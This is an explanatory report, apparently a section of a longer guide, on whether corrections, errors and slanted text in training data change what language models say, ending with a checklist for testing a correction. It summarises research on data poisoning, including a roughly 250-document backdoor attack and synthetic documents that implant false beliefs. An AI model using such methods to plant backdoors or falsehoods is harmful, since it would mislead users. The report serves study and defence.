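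Refusals make these scores harder to interpret, because fine-tuning can teach a model to decline questions about events covered in its training data. Sonnet 4 refused 47% of the questions in the middle period and 95% in the last. Asking a model for its cutoff is also unreliable. Grok 4 gave November 2023, about a year earlier than its answers indicated.

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to current models, using 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. They look for the month when accuracy levels off after falling. For GPT-6 Astra this was June 2026, two months after its reported cutoff of 30 April. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy also levelled off in June 2026, but it had started to fall in October 2025.

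The date also varied with the type of fact. For Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for market-wide price movements and August 2026 for economic policy, but there was no detectable decline for facts about the prices of individual assets. Some models had no clear date. When Li and colleagues resampled the questions, the estimates for Qwen3.5-122B mostly ranged from February 2025 to January 2026, and they detected no decline for the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

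These tests estimate when a model's knowledge ends, which is different from the version of Wikipedia it matches best. Using news questions, Pęzik and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1's knowledge ends at about October 2023, more than four years after the Wikipedia version that its 8B model matched best. A model could therefore pass a test of recent events and still have an old error in its weights.

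A tester can date the version behind an answer by asking about facts that changed at known times. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 3,511 questions about who holds a position. It compares each answer with a list of past and present holders to distinguish outdated names from ones the model made up. Testers could use Wikipedia's page histories to make the same comparison for corrected errors. If a model says Varnestad was born in 1974, the year probably comes from text written while the error was on the page, or from a later copy of that text. An answer of 1952 would match no version, so the model more likely made it up. An answer of 1947 would be ambiguous, because the article gave that year both before the mistake and after the correction.

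A model may give an outdated answer even if its training data included the newer text. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on 8,746 changes of office-holder and found cases where a model could produce the new name but preferred the old one. Adding a date to the question got the models to give the new name in 61% to 81% of those cases. This works because each name was right at a different time. It should help much less when a birth year has been corrected from 1974 to 1947, because 1974 was never right and a date in the question gives the model no reason to prefer 1947.

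## Predicting whether training will change the model's answer

A corrected sentence can be in the training data without changing the model's answer. Whether the answer changes depends partly on how the developer makes the next model. A developer who trains from scratch discards the old weights, so the new model learns 1947 or 1974 only from the texts in its training set. If the developer continues training an existing model instead, the correction also has to overcome whatever answer that model already tends to give.

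The gap between two answers gives a convenient measure of that preference:

gap = ln P(new answer) − ln P(old answer).

In the earlier example, a model gave 1974 a probability of 0.6 and the correction, 1947, a probability of 0.1. The gap for the correction is ln(0.1 ÷ 0.6), or about −1.8. The preferred answer changes when the gap rises above zero. Even if training raised the gap most of the way, to −0.2, 1974 would still be the more likely answer.

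### How a model learns and forgets a fact

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked step by step how a language model learns new facts. They took saved copies of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model, from three points in its training and resumed training with extra passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Because the subjects were invented, the model could only have learned about them from these passages. The researchers tracked the probability the model gave to the right ending for 1,800 test sentences. Some sentences came straight from a passage, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements.

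Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it gave the right endings jumped over the next few steps, then fell as training moved on to other text. When the researchers inserted a passage ten times, once every 100 steps, the gains accumulated because each exposure came before the previous gain had fully faded.

Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed:

share of the gain lost between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁),

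counting steps from the peak after the last exposure. The model therefore lost as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The constant a is the speed of forgetting. For a model with 7 billion parameters, resumed after 500 billion tokens of training, it was:

| Test sentence | Ten identical copies | Ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased | 0.25 | 0.23 |
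| Combining several statements | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Training on identical copies produced bigger jumps than training on paraphrases, but the model forgot what it had learned faster, and by the end of the experiment the two methods had achieved similar gains. Paraphrases did not always slow forgetting. In the version of the model whose training resumed after 1.5 trillion tokens, recall of paraphrased sentences faded equally fast with both methods, and the ability to combine statements faded faster after training on paraphrases.

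Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents for each of their false facts and varied the number of different prompts used to write them. Using more prompts hardly affected the models' answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved their use of the fact in other tasks. Seven identical copies of the article on Odile Varnestad might therefore teach a model to answer 1947 without helping it work out that she could have been an engineer on a bridge that opened in 1972.

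### Why rare facts often fail to stick

If a model loses everything it gained from one exposure to a fact before it sees the fact again, the gains don't accumulate, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models do badly on rare facts. Their term for the longest interval between exposures that still allows learning is the "learnability threshold". Their explanation fits Gu and colleagues' finding that models did better on answers that appeared on many training pages. But Chang and colleagues extrapolated the threshold from ten exposures in quick succession, and they expect it to vary between types of fact.

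The intervals in real training can be very long. During the first phase of training for Soofi S, the German government-funded model, the average English Wikipedia article came up about once every 4.7 trillion tokens. That is three times as much text as the most heavily trained OLMo copy in the experiment had processed in total. If Varnestad's birth year appears only in her article and a couple of mirrors, the model may retain neither 1974 nor 1947 and generate a made-up year when asked.

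A fact that also appears in newspapers, databases and synthetic rewrites comes up far more often in training, so its effect on the model is much more likely to accumulate. Corrections benefit from this repetition only if those other texts include them.

Larger models should need fewer exposures to a new passage, because the 7-billion-parameter OLMo gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter version did. But a model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from a new passage than one trained on 170 billion.

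### When the training text disagrees

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) studied facts that a model already knows, whereas the Mars passages had no competing claims. The researchers continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on texts about 52 established facts. Each fact had one plausible false alternative, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal. The texts imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic writing, and the researchers varied the share that gave the false answer.

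| False share of the texts | False answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% for all shares of false texts from 50% upwards, but the detailed results support it only at 90% and 100%. Another 25% to 35% of the answers typically matched neither version. When half of the texts were false, roughly 40% of the answers would therefore still have been correct, which gives the facts the models already knew a modest lead over the false ones.

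These percentages do not carry over directly to ordinary training. The training text covered only the 52 facts, with about 900 texts per fact, whereas in a normal run a fact would compete with everything else for space in the weights. Training on the false texts also sharply lowered scores on a test of commonsense reasoning, much more than training on true texts alone did. Late in training, the models' justifications for their false answers broke down into repetition.

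The models' answers often flipped suddenly after a long stable period. This may partly reflect the measurement, since the gap between two answers can close gradually while the preferred answer changes only when the gap reaches zero. Churina and colleagues also report bigger shifts for concrete, common facts than for specialised ones. This is surprising because a model has seen common facts more often, which might make its answers about them harder to change, but 52 facts are too few to confirm the pattern.

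The effect was weaker when the researchers trained the models in English and asked the same questions in Russian. The models gave fewer correct answers, but they shifted more towards unclear answers than towards the false one. A correction to the English Wikipedia might similarly leave a model's answers in Norwegian uncertain.

### Scattered errors and consistent falsehoods

The wrong texts in that experiment all agreed with one another, but errors on the web often don't. When errors disagree, the correct answer has an advantage even in a model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data and has no tendency to favor the truth. Suppose 50 texts say that Varnestad was born in 1947 and another 50 give a wrong year. If the wrong texts are divided equally among ten years, the model gives 1947 a probability of 50% and each wrong year 5%. If all 50 say 1974, the model gives each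 of the two years 50%.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models have any preference beyond this. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared equally often with a correct solution and with a wrong one. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in another they all followed one false rule. To remove the effect of vote-splitting, he added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce:

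correct share = P(correct) ÷ ( P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions ).

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50%.

| Model | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 3.08 billion parameters, different design | 56.6% | 49.3% |

The models slightly preferred the correct solution to random errors but did not prefer it to the consistent falsehood. On the main dataset, models with 26 million parameters or fewer showed no preference in either case, though the measure is biased downwards for very small models.

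One possible reason is that a model can learn a false rule once and apply it everywhere, but has to memorise random errors one at a time. In a further experiment, the wrong answer depended on a single visible digit in the problem, so the model could learn which error to expect. The correct share fell to between 43% and 45%. In the model used for Krestnikov's main comparison, the correct solution still beat that particular wrong one by about 65 to 35.

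An earlier version of the paper argued that models prefer correct answers because a true system compresses better than a false one. Krestnikov has withdrawn the evidence for this because his controls showed that vote-splitting explained most of it. In an exception to the main result, models slightly preferred the correct answer over another kind of single-rule error, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution.

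When the wrong solutions all followed one rule, a modest majority of false texts was enough to make the models prefer the false solution. They preferred it in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the texts were false, and in 90% when 80% were.

Krestnikov repeated part of the study with Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". After training on equal amounts of original and altered text, models preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, about the same as guessing.

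The correct answer probably has even less of an advantage when it is a birth year than when it is a sum. Correct solutions to mathematical problems follow a common rule, but 1947 is no easier to predict than 1974 unless the model also knows something related, such as when Varnestad graduated. Different typing mistakes on different mirrors would be fairly harmless, because no single wrong year would be repeated often. Circular citation spreads the same wrong year widely, and organised editors can likewise repeat one slant across many pages. Real slanted text, such as state media articles used in continued pretraining, often changes the emphasis rather than the answer, and this measure cannot capture that.

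### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents an attacker controls mattered more than their share of the training data, the measure often used to describe such attacks. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger phrase. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

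With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers did not see the attack succeed with 100 documents.

In the 250-document attack, the trigger appeared only in the attackers' documents, so no clean text contradicted the behaviour they taught. Clean training could still make the model forget it, and further clean training did gradually weaken a related backdoor that switched the output from English to German. A false claim about the capital of France, however, would have to compete with every text that names Paris as the capital, so the attack does not show that 250 documents can change any fact.

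Varnestad falls between the two cases. If only a dozen texts mention her birth year, a few hundred consistent documents might well be enough to change the model's answer, but the backdoor experiments did not test that.

The experiments by Slocum and colleagues are closer to the case of a known fact, because most of their false claims contradicted something the model had already learned. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 to 40,000 documents per claim. The model usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as generating a large one. This training came after all of the model's other training and concentrated on a single claim, so documents scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining might have much less effect.

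Some claims also took hold more easily than others, and the model's starting probabilities predicted this fairly well. Across 24 claims, the probability the model gave the false option before training explained about 60% of the variation in most of the later results. The model's own ratings of a claim's plausibility were less predictive. Someone who wants to predict the effect of a correction should therefore first measure the gap between the probabilities the existing model gives the old and new answers. If it already gives 1947 almost as much probability as 1974, a few new texts may be enough to change its answer.

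### Whether the source matters during training

A human reader would trust an encyclopedia over an anonymous quiz page, but language models usually train on text without source labels, so training can favor one source over another only through clues in the text itself.

Style is one clue to whether training will change a model's answer. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models on contradictory texts. The models learned faster from formal writing with few spelling mistakes and tended to favour its version of the facts. The pattern was clearer in larger models. The models seemed to prefer features shared by texts that agreed with most of the data, and the researchers could create new preferences and remove old ones by changing which features those texts shared. Wikipedia's style should therefore help a correction, but it would help a well-written hoax or an outdated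 mirror just as much.

Famous names seem to matter less. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and found no clear difference in the effect on the models' beliefs. Replacing technical language with everyday wording did weaken the effect on some tests. The two studies may be compatible, because all of Slocum and colleagues' documents about a claim supported it, so the model could not learn that documents citing one institution were more reliable than those citing another.

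Developers can also label each training document with its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average test score of a standard model trained on 50% more text.

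Adding a domain to a question could then change the model's answer. On a commonsense test, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site in front of each question and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. But replacing the domains with meaningless codes during training worked too, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the domains mainly group documents by source. The model may learn what text from each group is like without learning which group is right when they disagree.

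Domain labels would help little with the Varnestad correction, because the versions of her article from before and after June 2023 both carry the label en.wikipedia.org. The label would need to include the version's date to distinguish them, and the model would still have to learn that later versions are usually better.

### Whether the source matters in supplied documents

Retrieval differs from training because the model can see a source's name while it is answering. Results from retrieval therefore do not show what the model would learn from training on the same documents.

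Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, building or event, such as two different dates of birth. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed the same social media table twice and the government table once, all 13 models moved to the social media version, even though the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence.

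The models were swayed by repeated text rather than by the number of sources that agreed. When a single table named two social media users as its sources, the models still favored the government. Telling the models to judge the credibility of sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original order of preference. If a search returns three mirrors of an outdated article, a model could therefore favor the outdated version even when the corrected page is also in the results.

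In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar weakness in models' media literacy. They wrote documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and labelled each with a matching web address. In one task, the only document with an answer was untrustworthy, and they instructed the model to ignore such sources. Every model still repeated the untrustworthy information more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always.

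When asked, the same models could identify which sources were more reliable. They also did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did best. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have much lower error rates.

### Text marked as false

Wikipedia editors can tag a passage as disputed, and fact-checkers publish pages that repeat false claims to refute them. If models learned from the warning as well as the claim, such text would be safe to train on.

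Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of putting a warning at the top of every document about a false claim. A short warning stated that the document was synthetic and intended to make a language model believe something false. A longer one also listed the false details. The warnings weakened the models' belief in blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but made little or no difference for more plausible claims. When asked, the models easily identified the documents as untrustworthy, but they had still absorbed the claims.

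One possible reason the models learned the false claims despite the warnings is that a training step makes the false words more likely after the warning, and the change to the weights may carry over to contexts with no warning. Slocum and colleagues do not settle whether the models failed to process the warnings during training or processed them and learned the claims anyway.

The researchers used a different approach to keep models from believing a false set of facts. They trained the models on example conversations with an instruction to pretend the facts were true, then removed the instruction before testing. The same instruction was less effective in ordinary documents, which are much closer to pretraining data.

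This is a reason to doubt that a dispute tag protects a model from a plausible error, such as a wrong birth year. It does not prove that tags are useless, because the models were trained on thousands of documents that asserted one claim at length, with little or no text on the other side. A disputed Wikipedia article, by contrast, usually gives both versions. The tag may also never reach the model if the developer's software removes notices when it extracts the text.

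Debunking pages resemble the experiment even less. A good one repeatedly denies the false claim and also states the correct one, so it trains the model on the right answer too. Denials alone may not be enough. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that models repeated their original answer to a negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. This result concerns questions, not training, but it makes "Varnestad was not born in 1974" look like a riskier way to correct the year than "Varnestad was born in 1947", which contains no negation.

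Sutradhar and Roger's *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026) compares false facts trained into a model with false facts placed in its prompt, and finds that the trained-in facts hold up better when a user challenges them. The study neither confirms nor refutes the result on warnings, but its training method is relevant. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact in a labelled tag, and included some true facts under the same tag so that the tag would not become a sign that the following text was false. If that precaution was necessary, a warning used consistently across many unrelated falsehoods might teach a model to discount what follows it, even though warnings about a single claim did not.

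### Conditions that favour the old or the new statement

The table applies equally to corrections, errors and slanted claims because none of these mechanisms depends on which statement is true. Some rows extrapolate from results on small models or artificial facts, so they predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

| Condition | Favours the old statement | Favours the new statement | Main evidence |
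|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The developer continues training a model that strongly prefers the old answer | The model already gives the new answer a fair probability, or the developer starts from scratch | Slocum and colleagues, for continued training |
| Balance of texts | Old copies outnumber new ones | New copies outnumber old ones | Churina and colleagues; Krestnikov |
| Spacing | The new statement appears rarely, so the model forgets it between exposures | The new statement appears often, and again near the end of training | Chang and colleagues; the benefit of late exposure is an inference |
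| Agreement | The new texts contradict one another | The new texts all give the same answer | Krestnikov, mainly for mathematics |
| Existing coverage | Many other texts state the old version | Hardly any other text mentions the subject | Inference from Souly and colleagues |
| Style | The new text is informal or badly spelled | The new text is formal and resembles the majority of the data | Li and colleagues |
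| Warnings | Text that repeats a plausible old claim carries only a warning | Text states the new claim directly | Slocum and colleagues, for warnings; the rest is an inference |

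## Checking whether an official correction has reached the model

Testing whether a correction has reached a model is easier when an institution has published the correction with a date, because the tester doesn't have to argue about who is right. The European Union publishes corrigenda, notices that correct the wording of its laws. The RFC Editor, which publishes technical standards for the Internet (RFCs), keeps a public list of errata and marks some as verified. Scientific journals retract papers, and the Retraction Watch database lists the retractions.

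A corrigendum, erratum or retraction notice is a separate document, and copies of the original usually stay as they were. A Wikipedia editor, by contrast, changes the page itself, so the next crawl copies the new text.

### Corrected errors in training data

In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched four public training datasets for errors that these institutions had already corrected. Gracia preregistered the study, writing down the questions, measures and pass marks before running each step.

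| Corrections | Dataset | Number searched for | Old version present |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | EurlexResources, a collection of EU legal texts | 2,082 | 1,989 (95.5%) |
| EU law | FineWeb-2, French and Italian web pages | 1,764 | at least 124 (7.0%) |
| Internet standards | A sample of FineWeb, English web pages | 2,321 | at least 60 (2.6%) |
| Retracted papers | peS2o, a collection of scientific papers | 38,422 | about 12,229 (32%) |

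For EU law, Gracia took corrections that replace one wording with another and searched the dataset's copy of each act for both wordings. The 95.5% figure is less surprising than it looks, because EurlexResources holds acts as first published and Gracia found no corrigenda in it. Many of the errors are minor. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Without changes of scope, the count falls to 20. One of the serious corrections was to the French text of a directive on road transport workers' hours, and it changed the minimum time employers must keep records from one year to two.

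The web figures are minimums because Gracia read no more than five pages for each EU correction, and the FineWeb sample holds about 1/150 of the English collection. The figure for Internet standards also depends heavily on which date is used. It counts pages crawled more than a month after somebody reported the error. Counting from the last update to each erratum leaves only two cases, mostly because a migration in 2019 updated many entries.

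About a third of the retracted papers were in peS2o, including nearly half of those in health and biology. Gracia checked a sample of 145 of these papers and, for 79% of them, found no mention of the retraction in the corpus. But a retracted paper is not always wrong. The notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matched papers and plagiarism for 11%, and a plagiarised paper may report a true result.

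Six of the study's checks failed. The usual pass mark was 27 correct cases out of 30. The rule for finding errors in EurlexResources scored 24, so Gracia lengthened it, and it scored 30 on a new sample. The 95.5% therefore depends on a rule that Gracia changed after seeing the failures. The matching of retracted papers scored 25. Gracia kept that rule, checked another 150 matches, found 145 correct and reduced the total accordingly. Two attempts to estimate how widely EU errors circulate on the web also failed, so Gracia used the count of confirmed copies instead. The other two failures concerned later citations of retracted papers. peS2o contained almost no reference lists, and publishers' websites blocked many attempts to read how later papers had used the retracted ones.

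A single AI model, Claude, did all the readings and judgements. The only human reviewer was a law student, who checked the legal examples and a few other items. The full readings are public, so a lawyer could check them. Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool.

### Model answers about corrected law

Gracia then asked five models 59 closed-book questions whose answers differ between the published and corrected versions of a law. In 57% of their answers, the models gave neither version. When they gave one of the two, it was the erroneous published version 45% of the time, with a margin of error from 31% to 60%.

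Guessing between the old and corrected text would produce about the same result. The test had no control questions about passages that never needed correcting, so it cannot distinguish models that learned the old text from models that learned neither version.

Showing the models both versions without labels helps a little. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When Gracia labelled each passage with its date and as either the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases, and the smallest in 65%. The labels make this an easy test, but the result suggests that the larger models can use a correction when given one.

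Gracia also looked for a direct effect of the training data by comparing a legal language model, trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources, with the general model it was built from. Across 1,602 pairs of passages, the legal model preferred the erroneous version in 53.0% of pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. Finding an error in a training set is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned it.

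### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Retracted papers can also reach models through Wikipedia articles that cite them. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) found 1,181 citations of 833 retracted papers on the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of the citations before the paper was retracted and 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. The other 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start.

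By October 2024, editors had removed 55% of the 845 citations that initially lacked a warning and added a warning to 12%. The other 33% were still uncorrected. About 37% of all the citations had a warning in the article at some point, either from the start or added later.

The median time to a correction was 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years, counted from the retraction or the citation, whichever came later. By comparison, editors flag most hoaxes within an hour. A citation that stays uncorrected for the median time appears in about 44 monthly snapshots. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences, about five years in the health sciences and more than seven years in the life sciences. These figures exclude 83 citations that editors fixed before the official retraction.

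Shi and colleagues did not count a note in the reference list as a correction, because readers may never see it. RetractionBot, a program that marks retracted papers on Wikipedia, puts its notes mainly there. Editors tended to correct citations sooner once the bot had flagged them. The strict definition is also useful for studying training data, since developers may strip out reference lists before training. But the study did not track whether the claims themselves stayed in the article. An editor who deletes a footnote may leave the sentence it supported, and a model can still learn the finding from that sentence.

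### Knowing about a retraction and believing the finding

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no for 82% of them, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 for 88%. All the retractions came at least nine months before the models' estimated cutoffs.

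The models rarely claimed that a sound paper had been retracted. Given the full text of 34,070 sound papers, they made this mistake 55 times and correctly denied a retraction about 49,000 times. About 47,000 other answers were missing or in the wrong format. Given only titles and abstracts, as in the test on retracted papers, they made 28 false claims. Some news of retractions had reached the models' weights, because all three identified 14 of the retracted papers as retracted. Chance would have produced about one such agreement every two runs.

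The result is weak evidence of whether the models treat the findings as true. A model could correctly state that a treatment doesn't work without connecting this to the title of one retracted paper. It could also recall a retraction and still repeat the finding when a user asks about the treatment. The form of the question matters too, because models often justified a "no" by saying that the supplied text did not mention a retraction, which suggests that they searched the abstract instead of drawing on their training. Even when they correctly reported a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons.

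Asking a model about a retracted finding tests whether it still endorses the claim. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns* (Thelwall, 2025) did this with claims from retracted papers, and ChatGPT answered positively about two-thirds of the time. This is not an error rate, because some of the claims may be true despite the retraction, but at least one had been known to be false for more than a decade. In the same study, ChatGPT wrote 6,510 assessments of retracted or otherwise questionable papers. None mentioned a retraction or a serious concern, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, although the prompt had not asked about either.

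### Why the error outlasts the notice

An error has several advantages over its official correction:

1. **Other texts repeat it.** Papers, news reports and Wikipedia articles restate a finding in their own words, and each gives a model another chance to learn it.
2. **The correction is short and separate.** A retraction notice usually names the paper and gives a reason, but it may not say what is true instead. A dataset can easily include the paper and leave out the notice.
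3. **The original stays online unmarked.** A corrigendum does not alter the original publication of an EU law. The right wording appears in the corrigendum and in a separate consolidated version, so a new crawl of the original copies the old error again.
4. **New texts keep citing it.** Gracia found that 53% of a random sample of retracted papers had at least one citation a year or more after retraction. The median paper had only one, while a single paper received 637 of the 2,210.
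5. **Training does not connect the two.** Training on a notice makes the notice's words more likely after the paper's title. It probably does little to make the finding less likely in a text that never names the paper. Even a warning in the same document often fails to stop a model from learning a plausible claim, so a warning in a different document should do less.

McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) describe a study of soy labels and taste in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*. A journal retracted the study in April 2017, but 19 of its 94 citations date from after the retraction. When they asked ChatGPT in October 2026 for trustworthy research on the subject, it recommended the study without mentioning the retraction.

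News of a retraction seems to spread further when the finding is well known. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) compared 5,256 retracted papers with similar unretracted papers. Highly cited retracted papers lost more citations after retraction and attracted more online attention. The researchers' explanation is that people mostly share such news with others who already know the finding. If so, Thelwall's 161 well-known papers are a best case, and models probably contain even less information about retractions of obscure papers.

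Shi and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors were slower to correct citations of papers that academics had cited often, perhaps because such papers look authoritative. Editors were faster when a paper had received a lot of attention on Twitter.

### Repairs after training

A developer who finds an old error in a finished model could try to edit that one fact directly. AlphaEdit, a leading method for this, alters the weights so that the model completes a statement about a subject differently. Slocum and colleagues compared inserting false facts this way with inserting them by training on thousands of varied documents. The edited models often picked up one aspect of a new fact but failed to apply it in related tasks. The models trained on documents usually applied it, and they kept most of the plausible facts even when told that their training had included something false.

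This comparison may understate how well editing would work here. The researchers inserted detailed stories, which they had to split into many one-sentence edits, whereas Odile Varnestad's birth year is a single number. An edit might well make a model answer 1947. The greater risk is that the model would still use 1974 when reasoning in related tasks.

Another option is unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular information. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this on several sets of scientific claims, including 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote several questions about each claim, trained the models to forget the answers to some of the questions, and tested the models on all of them. A model that had lost a claim should also fail the reworded questions left out of the training.

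One of their methods, gradient difference, pushes the weights in two directions at once:

new weights = old weights − η × a × g(keep) + η × b × g(forget).

Here g is the gradient of the loss on each group of questions, η is the step size, and a and b set the balance between the two changes. The first change raises the probability of answers the developer wants to keep, and the second lowers the probability of unwanted answers. Another method, negative preference optimisation, penalises the model for giving the unwanted answers as much probability as the original model did. The version in the table also trains the model on material the developer wants to keep.

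| Model | Questions used for unlearning | Reworded questions | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, before | 88% | 85% | 59% |
| After gradient difference | 45% | 78% | 59% |
| After negative preference optimisation | 63% | 75% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 85% | 76% | 65% |
| After gradient difference | 68% | 75% | 65% |
| After negative preference optimisation | 33% | 13% | 51% |

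The figures are the shares of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers, so lower is better in the first two columns. In three of the four attempts, the model kept most of the knowledge when the question changed. The fourth attempt, on Llama, did remove it, but the model's score on general knowledge fell by 14 percentage points. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly suppress particular wordings, though the Llama result is an exception. They tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

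A model can also unlearn an answer without learning the correction. It passes this test if it no longer gives the answer based on the paper, even if it can't report the journal's retraction or the findings of later research. For example, a model that unlearned 1974 might give 1952 as Varnestad's birth year.

The remaining repair supplies the notice when a user asks a question, without changing the model's weights, and has had mixed results so far. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the papers. Three tools designed for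 research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not get all five right for any paper.

Missing metadata partly explains why some tools miss retractions. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* found that the research tool Undermind often detected a retraction when its record of the paper had "RETRACTED" in the title, but missed it when the title lacked the word. OpenAI's and Google's general research tools found the retraction notice on the open web. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Consensus cited 18 of 21 retracted papers without a warning in a June 2025 test by MIT Technology Review, and has since added retraction data from several sources.

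Without retraction data, better search can make a chatbot rely more on retracted work. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT was the best at identifying the paper behind the question, and it based 74 of its answers on retracted work, compared with one for DeepSeek.

Retrieving a dated notice looks like the most promising of these repairs, given how well the larger models used Gracia's labels. Machine-readable records already exist for RFC errata and retractions, and the EU's legal database links acts to their corrigenda, but a notice helps only when the software finds it.

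### A checklist for testing one correction

1. **Write down both versions, with the date and source of the correction.** Choose a correction at least several months older than the model's training data. For a retracted paper, choose a finding that later evidence contradicts, since a retraction for plagiarism leaves the truth of the finding open.
2. **Search the training data, if it is open.** Look separately for the old wording, the new wording and the notice, and check a sample of the matches by hand. This shows what the model could have learned.
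3. **Ask about the fact closed-book.** Use several wordings and allow "I don't know" as an answer. Count old, corrected, other and missing answers separately, because a model that gives neither version has not kept the error.
4. **Ask matching control questions.** Use similar passages that nobody has corrected. If the model does just as badly on those, it probably doesn't know the subject, and the old text may have nothing to do with its mistake.
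5. **Ask about the correction in a separate conversation.** Otherwise, the mention of a correction may change the model's answer about the fact.
6. **Set a task that depends on the fact without naming it.** For the directive, ask the model to write a record-keeping policy in French for a haulage company, and see whether it tells the company to keep records for one year or two.
7. **Show the model both versions.** Try them in both orders without labels, then with dates and labels. A model that succeeds only with labels needs the notice in its prompt.
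8. **Repeat the questions with search on.** Record whether the model cites the old source and whether it adds a warning. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes making awareness of retractions a standard part of evaluating AI systems for science.
9. **After any repair, test with new questions.** Include reworded questions, related facts that should not have changed and a test of general ability.

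## Establishing whether planted or slanted text has changed what models say

After an official correction, a tester can search for two dated wordings, the original and the corrected one. Slanted text is harder to trace because thousands of articles may share the slant without containing a false sentence, and it may change a model's tone without changing any of the facts the model states. If a chatbot praises a government, it may have learned this from that government's press, from sincere admirers or from its developer's fine-tuning.

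To show that a body of text has changed what models say, researchers need evidence of four things:

1. The text is in the training data.
2. The model has memorised parts of it. When a developer keeps the training data secret, this is often the only sign of exposure.
3. Adding the text to a model's training changes its answers more than adding similar text from elsewhere.
4. Models in public use show the pattern that such training would produce.

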